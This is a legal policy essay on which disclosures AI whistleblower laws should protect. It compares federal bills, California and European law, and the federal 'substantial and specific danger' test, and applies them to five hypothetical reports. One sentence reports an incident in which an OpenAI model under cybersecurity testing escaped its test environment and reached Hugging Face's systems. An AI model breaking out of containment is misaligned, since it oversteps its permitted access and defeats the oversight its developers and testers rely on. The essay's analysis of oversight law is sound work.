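# Which disclosures should an AI whistleblower law protect?

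## What a whistleblower law does, and why AI raises the question of scope

A whistleblower law forbids employers to punish people who report certain matters. Lawyers call such a report a protected disclosure. They call the punishment retaliation, which includes dismissal, demotion, threats and other harm. The core case in the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* is an employee who notices that his employer is breaking the law and tells the authorities. If the employer could fire him for reporting it, other employees would learn to keep quiet, so legislatures accept some interference with freedom of contract to enforce the law.

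A company that builds AI can create a serious danger without breaking any law, because legislatures have regulated little of what it does. If a whistleblower law protects only reports of illegality, an engineer who warns a government agency about such a danger may lose her job and have no remedy. But if the law protects any report about AI, an employee could give a competitor the company's most valuable secrets and claim protection as a whistleblower. California adopted one definition of protected disclosures in September 2025, when it enacted SB 53, its law on the most capable AI models. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AWPA), pending in Congress since May 2025, contains a different one.

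### How a retaliation claim works

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (AWPA) is only a bill, but it is a useful example because it follows the pattern of older statutes in other industries. In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an AI company emails a federal agency about a flaw in a model, and the company then fires the engineer.

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, so she qualifies. Her email must also be a protected disclosure, meaning it gives information about an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability", or about conduct she reasonably believes to be either. An AI violation is a breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. An AI security vulnerability is a lapse that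 could let someone steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art system. Finally, she must have written to a recipient on the bill's list, which does not include newspapers. The list consists of regulators, law enforcement agencies, the Attorney General, members and committees of Congress, supervisors, and colleagues with authority to investigate or stop the misconduct.

The bill forbids the company to discharge, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist, harass or otherwise discriminate against the employee "because of" her disclosure. The ban also covers the terms of "post-employment." For complaints to the Labor Department, the bill uses the burdens of proof in the federal aviation-safety whistleblower statute. The employee must show that her report contributed to the employer's decision. The employer then wins only if it shows by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same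 without the report.

She takes her complaint to the Secretary of Labor. If 180 days pass without a final decision, and she did not cause the delay in bad faith, she may sue in federal court and have a jury hear the case. If she wins, she gets her job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal fees.

If the email instead falls outside the definition of a protected disclosure, her claim under the statute would fail even if the company wrote in the dismissal letter that it was firing her because of the email. The statute forbids punishment only for protected disclosures. Private employers in the United States may generally dismiss people for any reason that no law forbids, however harsh the dismissal or accurate the employee's warning.

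A whistleblower whose report fits the definition may still be unable to prove that the employer retaliated because of it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the example of a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said that her departure had nothing to do with those concerns and attributed it to sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. According to the paper, almost no one could prove that the firing was retaliation. A burden of proof that favours the whistleblower would help in such a dispute, but only if the statute covers the report.

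### The American patchwork

No general federal whistleblower law protects an engineer at a private American company. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers federal employees, and for everyone else Congress has legislated by industry and by subject. The Federal Railroad Safety Act protects railroad workers who report breaches of rail-safety law or gross misuse of railroad funds. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) notes that it also protects their reports of "hazardous safety or security conditions". The Food Safety Modernization Act gives similar protection to people who process, pack and transport food. The Occupational Safety and Health Act applies to employers generally, but it protects complaints to the workplace-safety agency, and a model that endangers people outside the company is not obviously a workplace hazard.

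Employees of publicly traded companies can also use the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Two whistleblower lawyers explain in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026) that it may help an AI worker whose disclosure concerns securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An engineer who believes that a model is dangerous would therefore have to present her concern as one about what the company told its investors, which will sometimes be possible but is an odd way to report a safety problem.

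Whistleblower protections for particular sectors tend to follow disasters. Sayidali and colleagues trace Sarbanes-Oxley to the collapse of Enron, and the Dodd-Frank Act's protections to the financial crisis of 2008. Congress is still working sector by sector. In October 2026, the Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky announced a bill to protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction (*Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*, 2026).

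State law provides some protection. California's law matters most because most frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) have their headquarters there. Its general statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, protects only reports of legal violations, as do most other state statutes. Judges have also made rules that protect employees. These vary by state, but at a minimum they typically bar an employer from firing someone for a reason that contravenes a clearly established "public policy", which often includes firing someone for a warning that protects the public.

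The Institute for Law & AI points out that even lawyers often struggle to predict whether the judge-made rules apply to a given set of facts. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student who has compared the California and federal texts, thinks that an employee fired for disclosing a serious AI risk might well win a case under these rules, but adds that the law must assure employees beforehand that they will keep their jobs. That seems right, because a fair chance of winning a lawsuit years later does little to reassure someone deciding whether to disclose a risk.

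### The OpenAI exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

AI whistleblowing became a political issue through a dispute over contracts. In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was pressing departing employees to sign very broad nondisclosure and nondisparagement terms or lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) forbids someone to share specified information. OpenAI's terms would also have barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, even on the basis of facts already public.

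Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign the agreement. Gantt puts the equity he risked at about $1.7 million; Sayidali and colleagues say nearly $2 million. Under pressure from the press, OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the provisions. No court ruled on the agreements, so the law did not change and another developer could offer its staff a similar contract.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected to confidentiality agreements. They also wrote, in a passage that Bullock and Arnold quote, that ordinary whistleblower laws deal with lawbreaking, while many of the dangers that worried them were "not yet regulated".

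A ban on gagging contracts would not meet that second complaint, because an employee who has signed nothing can still lose her job over a report that no statute covers. Lawyers for the OpenAI employees then wrote to the SEC, arguing that the company's NDAs broke securities laws and SEC rules. The employees could take their grievance about contracts to a regulator as an alleged violation it had power to act on, but they had no violation to allege, and no such regulator to go to, over a fear about what a future model might do.

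The letter's thirteen signatories chose to sign it, so they are weak evidence of what AI employees in general believe. Gantt also cites an anonymous 2024 survey in which many employees of DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic expressed worry about their employers' approach, but being worried is not the same as knowing of a particular danger. Working through cases supports the letter's claim better. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose internal tests show that its new model, with a little manipulation, will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, misstates the test results in public and releases the model. After a disaster, a creative prosecutor might find a broad criminal statute that covers this conduct. But an employee has to decide whether to report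 it before any disaster, when nobody can be confident that it is illegal.

A real incident raises the same difficulty. In 2026 an OpenAI model undergoing cybersecurity evaluations broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it would have been unclear whether the law protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body.

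Law has lagged behind technology before. Bullock and Arnold give the example of Napster, a file-sharing service founded in 1999. Courts took years to settle whether it was legal, and in the meantime successors with slightly different designs appeared. AI differs in that few people outside the companies are in a position to notice a problem. Often only those who built a model know enough to identify its risks, and when the two lawyers wrote in mid-2025, the United States mostly did not require safety testing, outside audits or incident reports.

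The law need not protect everything an insider might disclose. The Institute for Law & AI, which favours wider protection, warns that a statute covering all disclosures about frontier models would let a company obtain a rival's model weights (the files that make up a trained model) by hiring someone with access to them. Public disclosure of a dangerous capability could also help others to reproduce it. The dispute is therefore mostly about which disclosures to protect, not whether AI employees should have protection at all.

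### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2024 about the company's allegedly illegal NDAs. On May 15, 2025, he introduced the AWPA as S.1792 with two other Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and three Democrats, Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. "Too many people working in AI feel they're unable to speak up," Grassley said in the announcement (reproduced by Capitol Releases). Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the companion bill in the House, H.R.3460. A later release from Grassley's office listed supporters including the National Employment Law Project, Public Knowledge and the Secure AI Project.

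Bullock and Arnold thought in mid-2025 that the bill was as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen, because it had support in both parties and no substantial resistance from industry. But LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, updated in June 2026, still lists the bill's latest action as its referral to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day it was introduced. BillSponsor recorded no vote in either chamber as of May 2026.

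Its sponsors have since tried to attach it to a larger bill. On June 24, 2026, Grassley and Coons submitted nearly identical provisions as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress treats as must-pass. The Congressional Record (2026) lists the amendment as "ordered to lie on the table", meaning that senators could call it up later but had not voted on it. It came too late for the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the bill, which the committee had reported eight days earlier. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still used the committee's version for the Senate when comparing it with the bill passed by the full House in mid-October.

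On December 8 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) announced a negotiated text based on its own bill and the House's. The announcement doesn't list individual provisions, so it doesn't show whether the negotiators added the whistleblower amendment. Another bill that could protect AI whistleblowers is the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June with a section on retaliation against them.

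The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bills it has not passed will lapse then. Unless the AWPA's provisions become law before that date, through the defence bill or some other measure, its supporters will have to reintroduce them.

### Five test reports

Definitions are easier to compare when applied to the same facts. In each of the five hypothetical cases below, an employee of a frontier developer reports something to a government agency, and the company fires her and admits the report was the reason. Causation is not in dispute, so the result depends on whether the law covers what she reported. Reports A and B adapt examples from the Institute for Law & AI and differ only in the kind of weapon.

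- Report A: The company has released a model although its own tests show that the model gives effective help in making biological weapons, and the release breaks no law.
- Report B: The company has released a model although its own tests show that the model gives effective help in making conventional explosives and using them in attacks, and again the release breaks no law.
- Report C: The company has departed from its published safety framework, the document in which it tells the public what tests and safeguards it will apply.
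- Report D: The company protects its model weights so poorly that an outsider could steal them.
- Report E: The employee, who has no single alarming test result to point to, judges from her knowledge of the work that a planned release is reckless.

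## Reports that a law has been broken

A violation test protects a report only if it concerns a breach of law. It does not protect the employees who made reports A and B, because the releases they reported broke no law. Protection for report C, about a company that departed from its published safety framework, depends on whether any law obliges the company to follow its framework and whether the whistleblower statute covers breaches of that law.

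### Whose law counts

California's Labor Code section 1102.5 protects reports of violations of almost any law. It forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee for disclosing information that she has reasonable cause to believe reveals a violation of a federal or state statute, or of a federal, state or local rule or regulation. An engineer at an AI company who reported unpaid overtime or tax fraud would have the same protection as one who reported a breach of an AI statute.

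The AWPA's violation test covers only breaches of federal law connected with AI, but that connection may be broad. The U.S. Senate text counts breaches related to AI and also those "committed during" its development, deployment or use. Lying to investors about a model's test results is a breach related to AI. The "committed during" wording arguably also covers a company that underpays the staff who train a model, although that breach has nothing to do with what the model can do. A court might still be reluctant to hear a wage dispute under an AI statute.

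Section 113 of the Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, looks narrower than the AWPA. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a commentary by the law firm DLA Piper, lists the House version of the AWPA among the bills that the draft incorporates. But section 113 leaves out the AWPA's language on failures to respond to dangers and its category of security vulnerabilities. The remaining definition covers only violations of federal law "related to the development, deployment, or operation" of AI.

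The official *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the section even more narrowly, as protecting people who report "a violation of federal AI law". The draft's wording would cover the lie to investors, but the summary's phrase, taken literally, would not, because securities law is not AI law.

Besides reports of AI violations, section 113 of the draft protects "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of the federal civil-service code, 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(8) and (9), a clause the summary leaves out. Paragraph (8), the core of the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 (WPA), covers disclosures of a violation of any law, gross mismanagement, and a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, among other things. If section 113 extends that list to private AI companies, it protects far more than reports of broken federal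 law, and even report A might qualify.

It is unclear whether the clause does so. Congress wrote paragraph (8) for federal employees and applicants for federal jobs, so an AI company could argue that none of its employees can make a disclosure "under" it. But section 113 applies to employers engaged in commerce, and the clause would have almost no effect on them if the company were right. Courts try to avoid readings that leave words without effect, so the broad reading seems better. An employee who relied on it would still be risking their job. Neither DLA Piper nor the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the draft with state laws, mentions the clause.

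### What became of section 113

Obernolte and Trahan turned one part of the draft into a bill in July 2026, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported. H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps the draft's rules on safety frameworks, audits and incident reports. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. It contains no whistleblower provision.

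The sponsors' announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), gives no reason for the omission. The bill would set up a confidential way for any "member of the public" to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department. An employee could presumably use it, but nothing in the bill would stop her employer from firing her if it found out.

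By the autumn, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded no action on the bill after its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. A cosponsor was pushing for a committee vote in September, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). Even committee approval would not have guaranteed progress. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those bills had reached the House floor.

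### The European list

The European Union's Directive 2019/1937 protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, including product safety, transport safety, public health, consumer protection, data protection and the security of network and information systems. A breach is an act that is unlawful or that defeats the object or purpose of the rules, so the Directive can protect someone who reports a company for exploiting a loophole. It also covers reports of breaches that have not yet happened but are very likely to. Member states may extend the protection to other areas of law.

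The list did not include AI in 2019. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. It took effect on 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. Some of the Act's duties began earlier, including those on developers of general-purpose models, which began in August 2025. For the year in between, the Directive protected an employee who reported a breach of those duties only if the breach also fell within a field already on the list, such as product safety or data protection.

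The AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. In Europe, the employee who made report A could therefore argue that the release broke a law, because a company that knowingly releases a model that helps with biological weapons has failed to mitigate the risk. If she also followed the Directive's rules on channels, she would have a reasonable case. A violation test can protect more disclosures in Europe than in the United States because Europe has more laws on AI.

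### The case for and against the test

The main advantage of a violation test is that both sides can look up the rule. An employee or her lawyer can compare what she saw with its wording, and the company can train its managers on it in advance. A judge in a retaliation case does not have to decide how dangerous a model is, because the legislature has already decided that the conduct is bad enough to forbid.

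The test also ties protection to enforcement. An agency that learns of a breach can investigate, impose a fine or go to court. If it learns of a danger that breaks no law, it may have no power to act, and the company will have lost control of confidential information for little public benefit. This argument is weakened by the fact that Congress can respond to a lawful danger by legislating. The FRONTIER Act would weaken it further, because the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order on finding an imminent catastrophic risk, whether or not the company had violated anything. The Secretary would then need reports of lawful dangers, which a violation test does not protect.

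If the law protects only reports that a law has been broken, employees can predict whether they are protected when the duty is specific, such as a deadline for reporting an incident. Protection is much less predictable under general prohibitions on fraud or deception, which lawyers can argue about for years. The people who understand a model's behaviour are also mostly engineers. An engineer may be certain of what a test found but have no idea whether any statute forbids what the company did next, and her protection depends on that legal question.

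The larger objection, made in the "Right to Warn" letter, is that the law has no rule yet for many of the dangers. A violation test can also protect a minor report while leaving a more serious one unprotected. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to renew a disclosure statement every year, with a penalty of $10,000 for each day of noncompliance. If Congress passed that bill together with a pure violation test for federal AI law, an employee who reported a late renewal would be protected, but the employee who made report A might not be.

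### How new AI statutes widen the test

A violation test refers to other laws, so its coverage grows whenever a legislature adds one. SB 53 is an example. Since January 2026 it has required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. From that date, a Californian employee who reported a departure from the framework was reporting a violation of a state statute, and section 1102.5 covered her report although nobody had amended section 1102.5. (SB 53 has its own whistleblower section as well, which sets a catastrophe threshold for reports of danger but also covers violations of SB 53 itself.)

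Federal AI legislation would also widen the range of reports that the AWPA covers. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and forbid them from knowingly making inaccurate statements in the reports they publish about new models. Large developers would also need a yearly outside audit of their compliance with their own frameworks. Once these duties were in force, a company that breached one while developing AI would be breaking federal law, and an employee who reported the breach would fall within the AWPA's existing definition.

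This feature weakens the complaint that violation tests cannot keep up with technology. But coverage grows only as far as the new duties do, and those duties leave out a good deal.

SB 53 and the June draft require only frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to follow a framework. The FRONTIER Act would cover developers with both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing would be exempt from all three, so its employees would gain nothing from the new duties.

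The duties are also mostly procedural. The FRONTIER Act would make a company write down how it decides whether to release a model, but it would not directly forbid the release of a dangerous one unless the Secretary had issued an order. An employee could report that the company had skipped a step in its own process, but she might have no violation to report if it had followed every step and still released a dangerous model.

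The range of reports this test protects can shrink as well as grow, because it depends on which laws are in force. In the June draft, the duties on frameworks and audits would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, while section 113, the whistleblower provision, has no expiry date. If those duties expired, section 113 would remain in force but protect fewer reports.

Preemption, meaning a federal law that displaces state law, could have a similar effect. DLA Piper and the Future of Privacy Forum thought that the June draft could displace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Courts would have to decide whether SB 53's obligations are "new", and whether a duty to follow a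 framework, as distinct from a duty to publish one, concerns transparency. The bill sets no delay for preemption, but gives large developers at least a year before they must have a framework. If courts answered yes to both questions, a company could depart from its published framework during that period without breaking state or federal AI law, and report C would lose the protection it has in California now.

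After that year, section 1102.5 would cover report C again, because it protects reports of federal violations and the FRONTIER Act does not preempt generally applicable state laws. An employee in a state without a comparable statute would need Congress to pass the AWPA as well to be protected.

### Adding state law to the federal bill

Most of the important AI rules in the United States are currently state rules, which the AWPA's violation test does not cover. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Congress to pass the bill, ideally in a stronger form. They propose an amendment that would count violations of any state law to the extent that it relates to the development, deployment or use of AI. It would also add state regulators and state attorneys general to the list of recipients, since a federal agency can do little with a report that someone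 has broken a California statute.

California, New York, Colorado and Illinois have enacted or are considering AI legislation on matters from safety frameworks to discrimination, and the gap between state and federal law is expected to widen before it closes. Without the amendment, the federal statute would not protect a researcher who reports a breach of California's framework rules, and federal law would protect less than some states already do.

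They cite the WPA as precedent, since it protects disclosures about a violation of "any law, rule, or regulation" and does not distinguish between federal and state law. The precedent is helpful but less close than it seems, because the WPA governs how the federal government treats its own staff, while the AWPA would impose liability on private employers across the country. The amendment would also let each state legislature enlarge that liability by passing a new AI law.

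Gitau and colleagues concede that the change "adds doctrinal complications" but do not specify them. Some are easy to foresee. The Labor Department and the federal courts would have to interpret state AI statutes, perhaps before any state court had. The same conduct could be lawful in Texas and unlawful in California, so a company with offices in both would need to know which state's law applied to a model it trained in one place and sold everywhere. And if Congress displaced state AI laws, a court would have to decide whether an employee could still rely on a statute the state could no longer enforce.

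None of these objections seems strong enough to rule out the amendment. Because the bill requires only a reasonable belief, a court would not always have to settle what the state law means. The amendment is also narrow, because it excludes state laws unrelated to AI. It would matter most to employees outside California, who may not have a state statute like section 1102.5. Californians would mainly gain additional remedies, including the AWPA's double back pay.

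### When a broken promise is a broken law

The answer for Report C differs under almost every definition. The answers in the table apply if the departure from the framework broke no law other than one requiring the company to follow it. The table does not cover protection for reports of danger.

| Definition | Breaches that count | Is report C protected? |
|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Federal, state or local law on any subject | Yes, if SB 53 obliges the company to follow its framework |
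| AWPA, violation test only | Federal law connected with AI | No |
| AWPA with the amendment by Gitau and colleagues | The same, plus AI-related state law | Yes, if SB 53 obliges the company to follow its framework |
| Great American AI Act draft, section 113 | Federal law related to AI | Yes, while the draft's own framework duty is in force |
| FRONTIER Act alone | None; it has no whistleblower provision | No, even though the departure would be unlawful |
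| EU Directive with Article 87 | The AI Act and EU law in listed fields | Only if the departure also infringes the AI Act |

In Europe, developers may sign a voluntary code of practice and rely on it to demonstrate that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs the code and then ignores the framework it adopted under the code has not necessarily infringed the Act, but it has undermined its own evidence of compliance. This gives an employee good grounds to suspect an infringement.

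An employee is in a strong position when a statute requires the company to follow its framework, because she does not have to show that departing from it was dangerous. Showing that the company skipped an outside test required by the framework before release is enough, even if the model turned out to be harmless.

A company can also break the law by misdescribing what it does. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive practices, so a developer may violate it by falsely telling customers that it runs a safety test on every model. A false statement to investors may violate securities law. Both violations consist of deceiving people, so a promise that the company made sincerely and later abandoned may not qualify.

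That leaves several kinds of broken promise outside the law. A company may have made its promise, such as reserving computing power for safety research, in a speech or blog post instead of in its framework. The company may be too small for the statute to cover. Or it may weaken its framework first, which the June draft would allow as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. An employee who objected that the company had dropped an important safeguard to release a model on time would then be describing a lawful decision.

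There is a good argument for protecting reports of broken safety commitments whether or not a statute makes them binding. Governments and customers decide how far to trust a developer partly by what it has published, and usually only insiders can tell whether the company is doing what it said. The employer can hardly call the standard unpredictable, since it wrote it. Protection would not turn every promise into a legal duty. The company could still depart from a commitment and explain to the agency why that was sensible, but it could not fire the person who told the agency.

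If the law protects reports of broken commitments, companies might promise less, or promise it more vaguely. This risk seems small for the largest developers in California, because SB 53 already requires them to publish a framework and penalises departures from it. The risk is more serious for smaller companies, which publish commitments voluntarily. A sensible compromise would cover published commitments about safety but not internal policies, which deal with everything from code review to travel expenses and which outsiders have never relied on.

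Even with that addition, the employee's protection would depend on what the company had chosen to promise. A developer whose framework never mentions biological weapons could release the model in report A without breaking a promise.

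## Reports of a substantial and specific danger

A danger test protects a report of a "substantial and specific danger" whether or not the company broke a law or a promise. The *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, written in 2025 by a panel advising California's governor, seemed to suggest protecting reports of risky conduct only where the conduct violated company policy. Bullock and Arnold (2025) objected in their comments on the draft that this would discourage companies from adopting strong policies. They pointed out that existing laws covering dangers from lawful conduct depend on how serious and likely the risk is, and they recommended the wording Congress wrote for federal employees.

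### The test for federal employees

The WPA protects a federal employee's report of information that she reasonably believes is evidence of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The provision, 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(8), defines neither "substantial" nor "specific", and judges have relied on a 1978 Senate report. In the report's two examples, the law protects a Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineer who alleges that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate, but not an Environmental Protection Agency employee who complains that the agency does too little for the environment.

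The leading case concerns Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, which patrols parks and parkways around Washington. In November 2003 she told a Washington Post reporter that her force had too few officers to keep the public safe. Her superiors put her on leave three days after the article appeared and dismissed her the following July. She appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), the tribunal for federal employees, which ruled against her because reasonable people could differ over police budgets.

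The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that the board had used the wrong test. Reasonable disagreement may defeat a claim of gross mismanagement, wrote Judge Prost (2008), in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior*, but a dispute over policy can also reveal a danger, and Congress protected reports of danger separately. Her opinion gave three factors for deciding whether a danger qualifies:

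- How likely the harm is. A danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" does not count.
- How soon the harm may come. Harm in the near future counts for much more than harm in the distant future.
- How grave the consequences would be.

Likelihood and timing determine whether the danger is specific, and gravity determines whether it is substantial.

Two years later, in the second *Chambers v. Department of the Interior*, Dyk (2010) applied the factors to Chambers's statement that accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, where two officers now often patrolled instead of the recommended four. The court protected the statement because traffic accidents are a serious danger, she had named the cause, and the harm had already happened. But it did not protect her disclosure that she had asked for $8 million more for the next year. Chambers argued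 that the lack of money had caused the shortage of officers and therefore the danger. The judges replied that the figure itself revealed no danger. An AI employee who reports a dangerous model and attaches the safety team's budget could similarly lose protection for the attachment.

According to Government Executive's *Legal Briefs* (1999), Richard Herman, a psychologist at a federal prison camp, accused the prison of not following procedures to protect suicidal inmates, and the prison then reassigned him. The Federal Circuit agreed with the board that he had made no protected disclosure. Prost cites the decision for the rule that a danger "only potentially arising in the future" does not qualify.

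Both employees warned that inadequate precautions could lead to deaths, but only one won, and that employee could point to accidents that had already occurred. If the test required past harm, it would be nearly useless for preventing a first disaster. Under the 2010 opinion, however, an employee can also succeed by describing "detailed circumstances giving rise to a likelihood of impending harm".

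Two of the earlier cases Dyk lists show what such detail looks like. In the first, a designer of body armour complained that real anti-personnel mines posed a much greater threat than the one he had been told to design for, so soldiers relying on the armour could be killed or maimed. The board protected his complaint. In the second, an employee of an agency that transports nuclear weapons objected to a proposal to hand safety management to people without the right education and experience. The court let her claim proceed even though the agency had only proposed the change. But it decided only that the board could hear her case, so the ruling is weaker support than the armour decision.

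### Private employers in Illinois and New York

Most American workers are not federal employees, and few states protect them for reporting a substantial and specific danger. One exception is Illinois, whose Whistleblower Act, as quoted by the Institute for Law & AI, protects an employee with a "good faith belief" that the employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". The Act covers all employees in Illinois, whatever their industry.

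New York Labor Law section 740 also uses the words "substantial and specific" but requires a reasonable belief. Before 2022, a private employee generally had to show that the employer had actually broken a law and that the violation created a substantial and specific danger. The amended statute protects a report of either a violation or a danger. Report A, about the lawful release of a model that helps with biological weapons, would not have been protected under the old wording, however clear the danger was. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends New York's protection for reports of dangers as a model for AI legislation.

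These statutes weaken the objection that a danger test is too vague to impose on private companies. Employers in two large states already operate under such a test, and most of them have far less technical expertise than a frontier developer for judging whether an employee's warning is sound. But the statutes protect people based on where they work, so they do little for employees in California.

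An employer in either state might also argue, though the argument seems weak, that its own activity poses no danger because the harm would come from a criminal who misuses the model. In the body-armour case, the designer's complaint qualified even though an enemy's mines, not the armour, would have killed the soldiers. Releasing a product that makes a third party much more dangerous is an activity of the company that releases it.

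### Companies with federal contracts

Federal law may already protect some AI employees who report dangers. Under 41 U.S.C. 4712, a federal contractor, subcontractor or grantee may not punish an employee for disclosing, to a listed recipient, what she reasonably believes is evidence of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A parallel statute, 10 U.S.C. 4701, covers contractors of the Defense Department and NASA. A developer that sells its models to an agency under an ordinary contract is a contractor, so these statutes cover its staff.

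As written, the statute does not require the danger to have anything to do with the contract. The other wrongs on the list are mismanagement of a federal contract or grant, waste of federal funds, abuse of authority relating to a contract or grant, and violations of law related to one. A company could reply that Congress was concerned with public money throughout and meant only dangers that arise from government work. The plain reading is stronger, because Congress tied every item except danger to federal money. On that reading, an engineer who tests a consumer chatbot could rely on the statute because a different team sells a version to the Department of Energy.

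Coverage still has gaps. If a subsidiary signs the contract, an employee of the parent company has to show that her own employer is a contractor or subcontractor. Agencies also buy some new technology through "other transaction" agreements, which procurement law treats separately from ordinary contracts, and a company could argue that signing one does not bring it under the statute. Present law also largely excludes intelligence work. An employee may not know what her company has signed, and the statute does not cover a developer with no federal business. Protection that depends on a company's customers is a poor substitute for a rule about AI, although a lawyer advising whoever wrote report A should check it first.

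Congress has nearly finished a bill to strengthen the contractor statutes, the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act (S. 4631), which the Senate passed on May 21, 2026. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) puts danger in a separate clause from the items about contracts, which would make the broad reading harder to argue against. The bill would also protect people who refuse an order to break a law related to a contract, bar federal officials from requesting reprisals, and prevent employers from using arbitration agreements to keep claims out of court.

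The House passed its own version by voice vote on July 20, according to House Oversight Democrats in *Ranking Member Robert Garcia and Chairman James Comer Pass Bipartisan Bill* (2026). That version leaves out contractors of the intelligence agencies, according to FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors*. On November 30 the House took up the Senate's bill, which Newsroom America's *House Returns Monday to Vote on Whistleblower, Transplant and Boxing Bills* (2026) listed "as amended" under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The chair declared that the ayes had won the voice vote, but a member objected that a quorum was not present and the House postponed the decision, as Bureaucracy Times reported in *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026). If the House approves an amended text, the Senate will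 have to accept the changes before this Congress ends in January. The existing protection for reports of danger stays in force even if the bill fails.

### Report A under the three factors

Report A easily meets the requirement that the danger be substantial, because a biological attack could kill a great many people. The standard is not high. In a dispute about hospital security, the MSPB held that the prospect of bodily injury to staff was serious enough. Report B, about conventional explosives, would therefore also describe a substantial danger.

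Timing also supports the employee's case. The danger is the public availability of effective help, and it already exists because the company has released the model. Someone could misuse it today. The company would say that the harm is remote because an attacker might still need months or years to obtain materials and learn laboratory technique, but the danger exists even during that delay.

The company would dispute the likelihood of harm. Its tests show what the model can do, not that anybody will use it to attack. Harm requires a person with the intention, the materials and enough skill to follow the instructions, and a defence lawyer would call that chain speculative. The employee's best answer is the Senate report's example of an engineer who warns about a reactor's inadequate cooling system. Such a system harms nobody until something else goes wrong in the reactor, and a serious accident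 at any one plant is improbable in a given year, but the report still treated the warning as plainly protected.

The Federal Circuit's opinions do not clearly allow the extreme gravity of a danger to make up for its low probability. Suppose that releasing a model adds a one-in-200 chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people. The expected toll is 500 deaths, probably far more than two missing patrol officers would cause on a parkway. Yet a judge who treats likelihood as a separate requirement could dismiss the first danger as improbable and protect only disclosures about the second. The opinions do not require this, since they describe the factors as guides. Still, an AI whistleblower law should settle the point by letting the required likelihood fall as the possible harm grows.

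Report A would probably pass because it identifies a specific model and capability, and the tests that revealed the capability. This makes it much closer to the reactor engineer's allegation than to general criticism of an agency. The employee's case would be weaker if she reported only that models in general were becoming useful to terrorists.

### New, delayed and disputed harms

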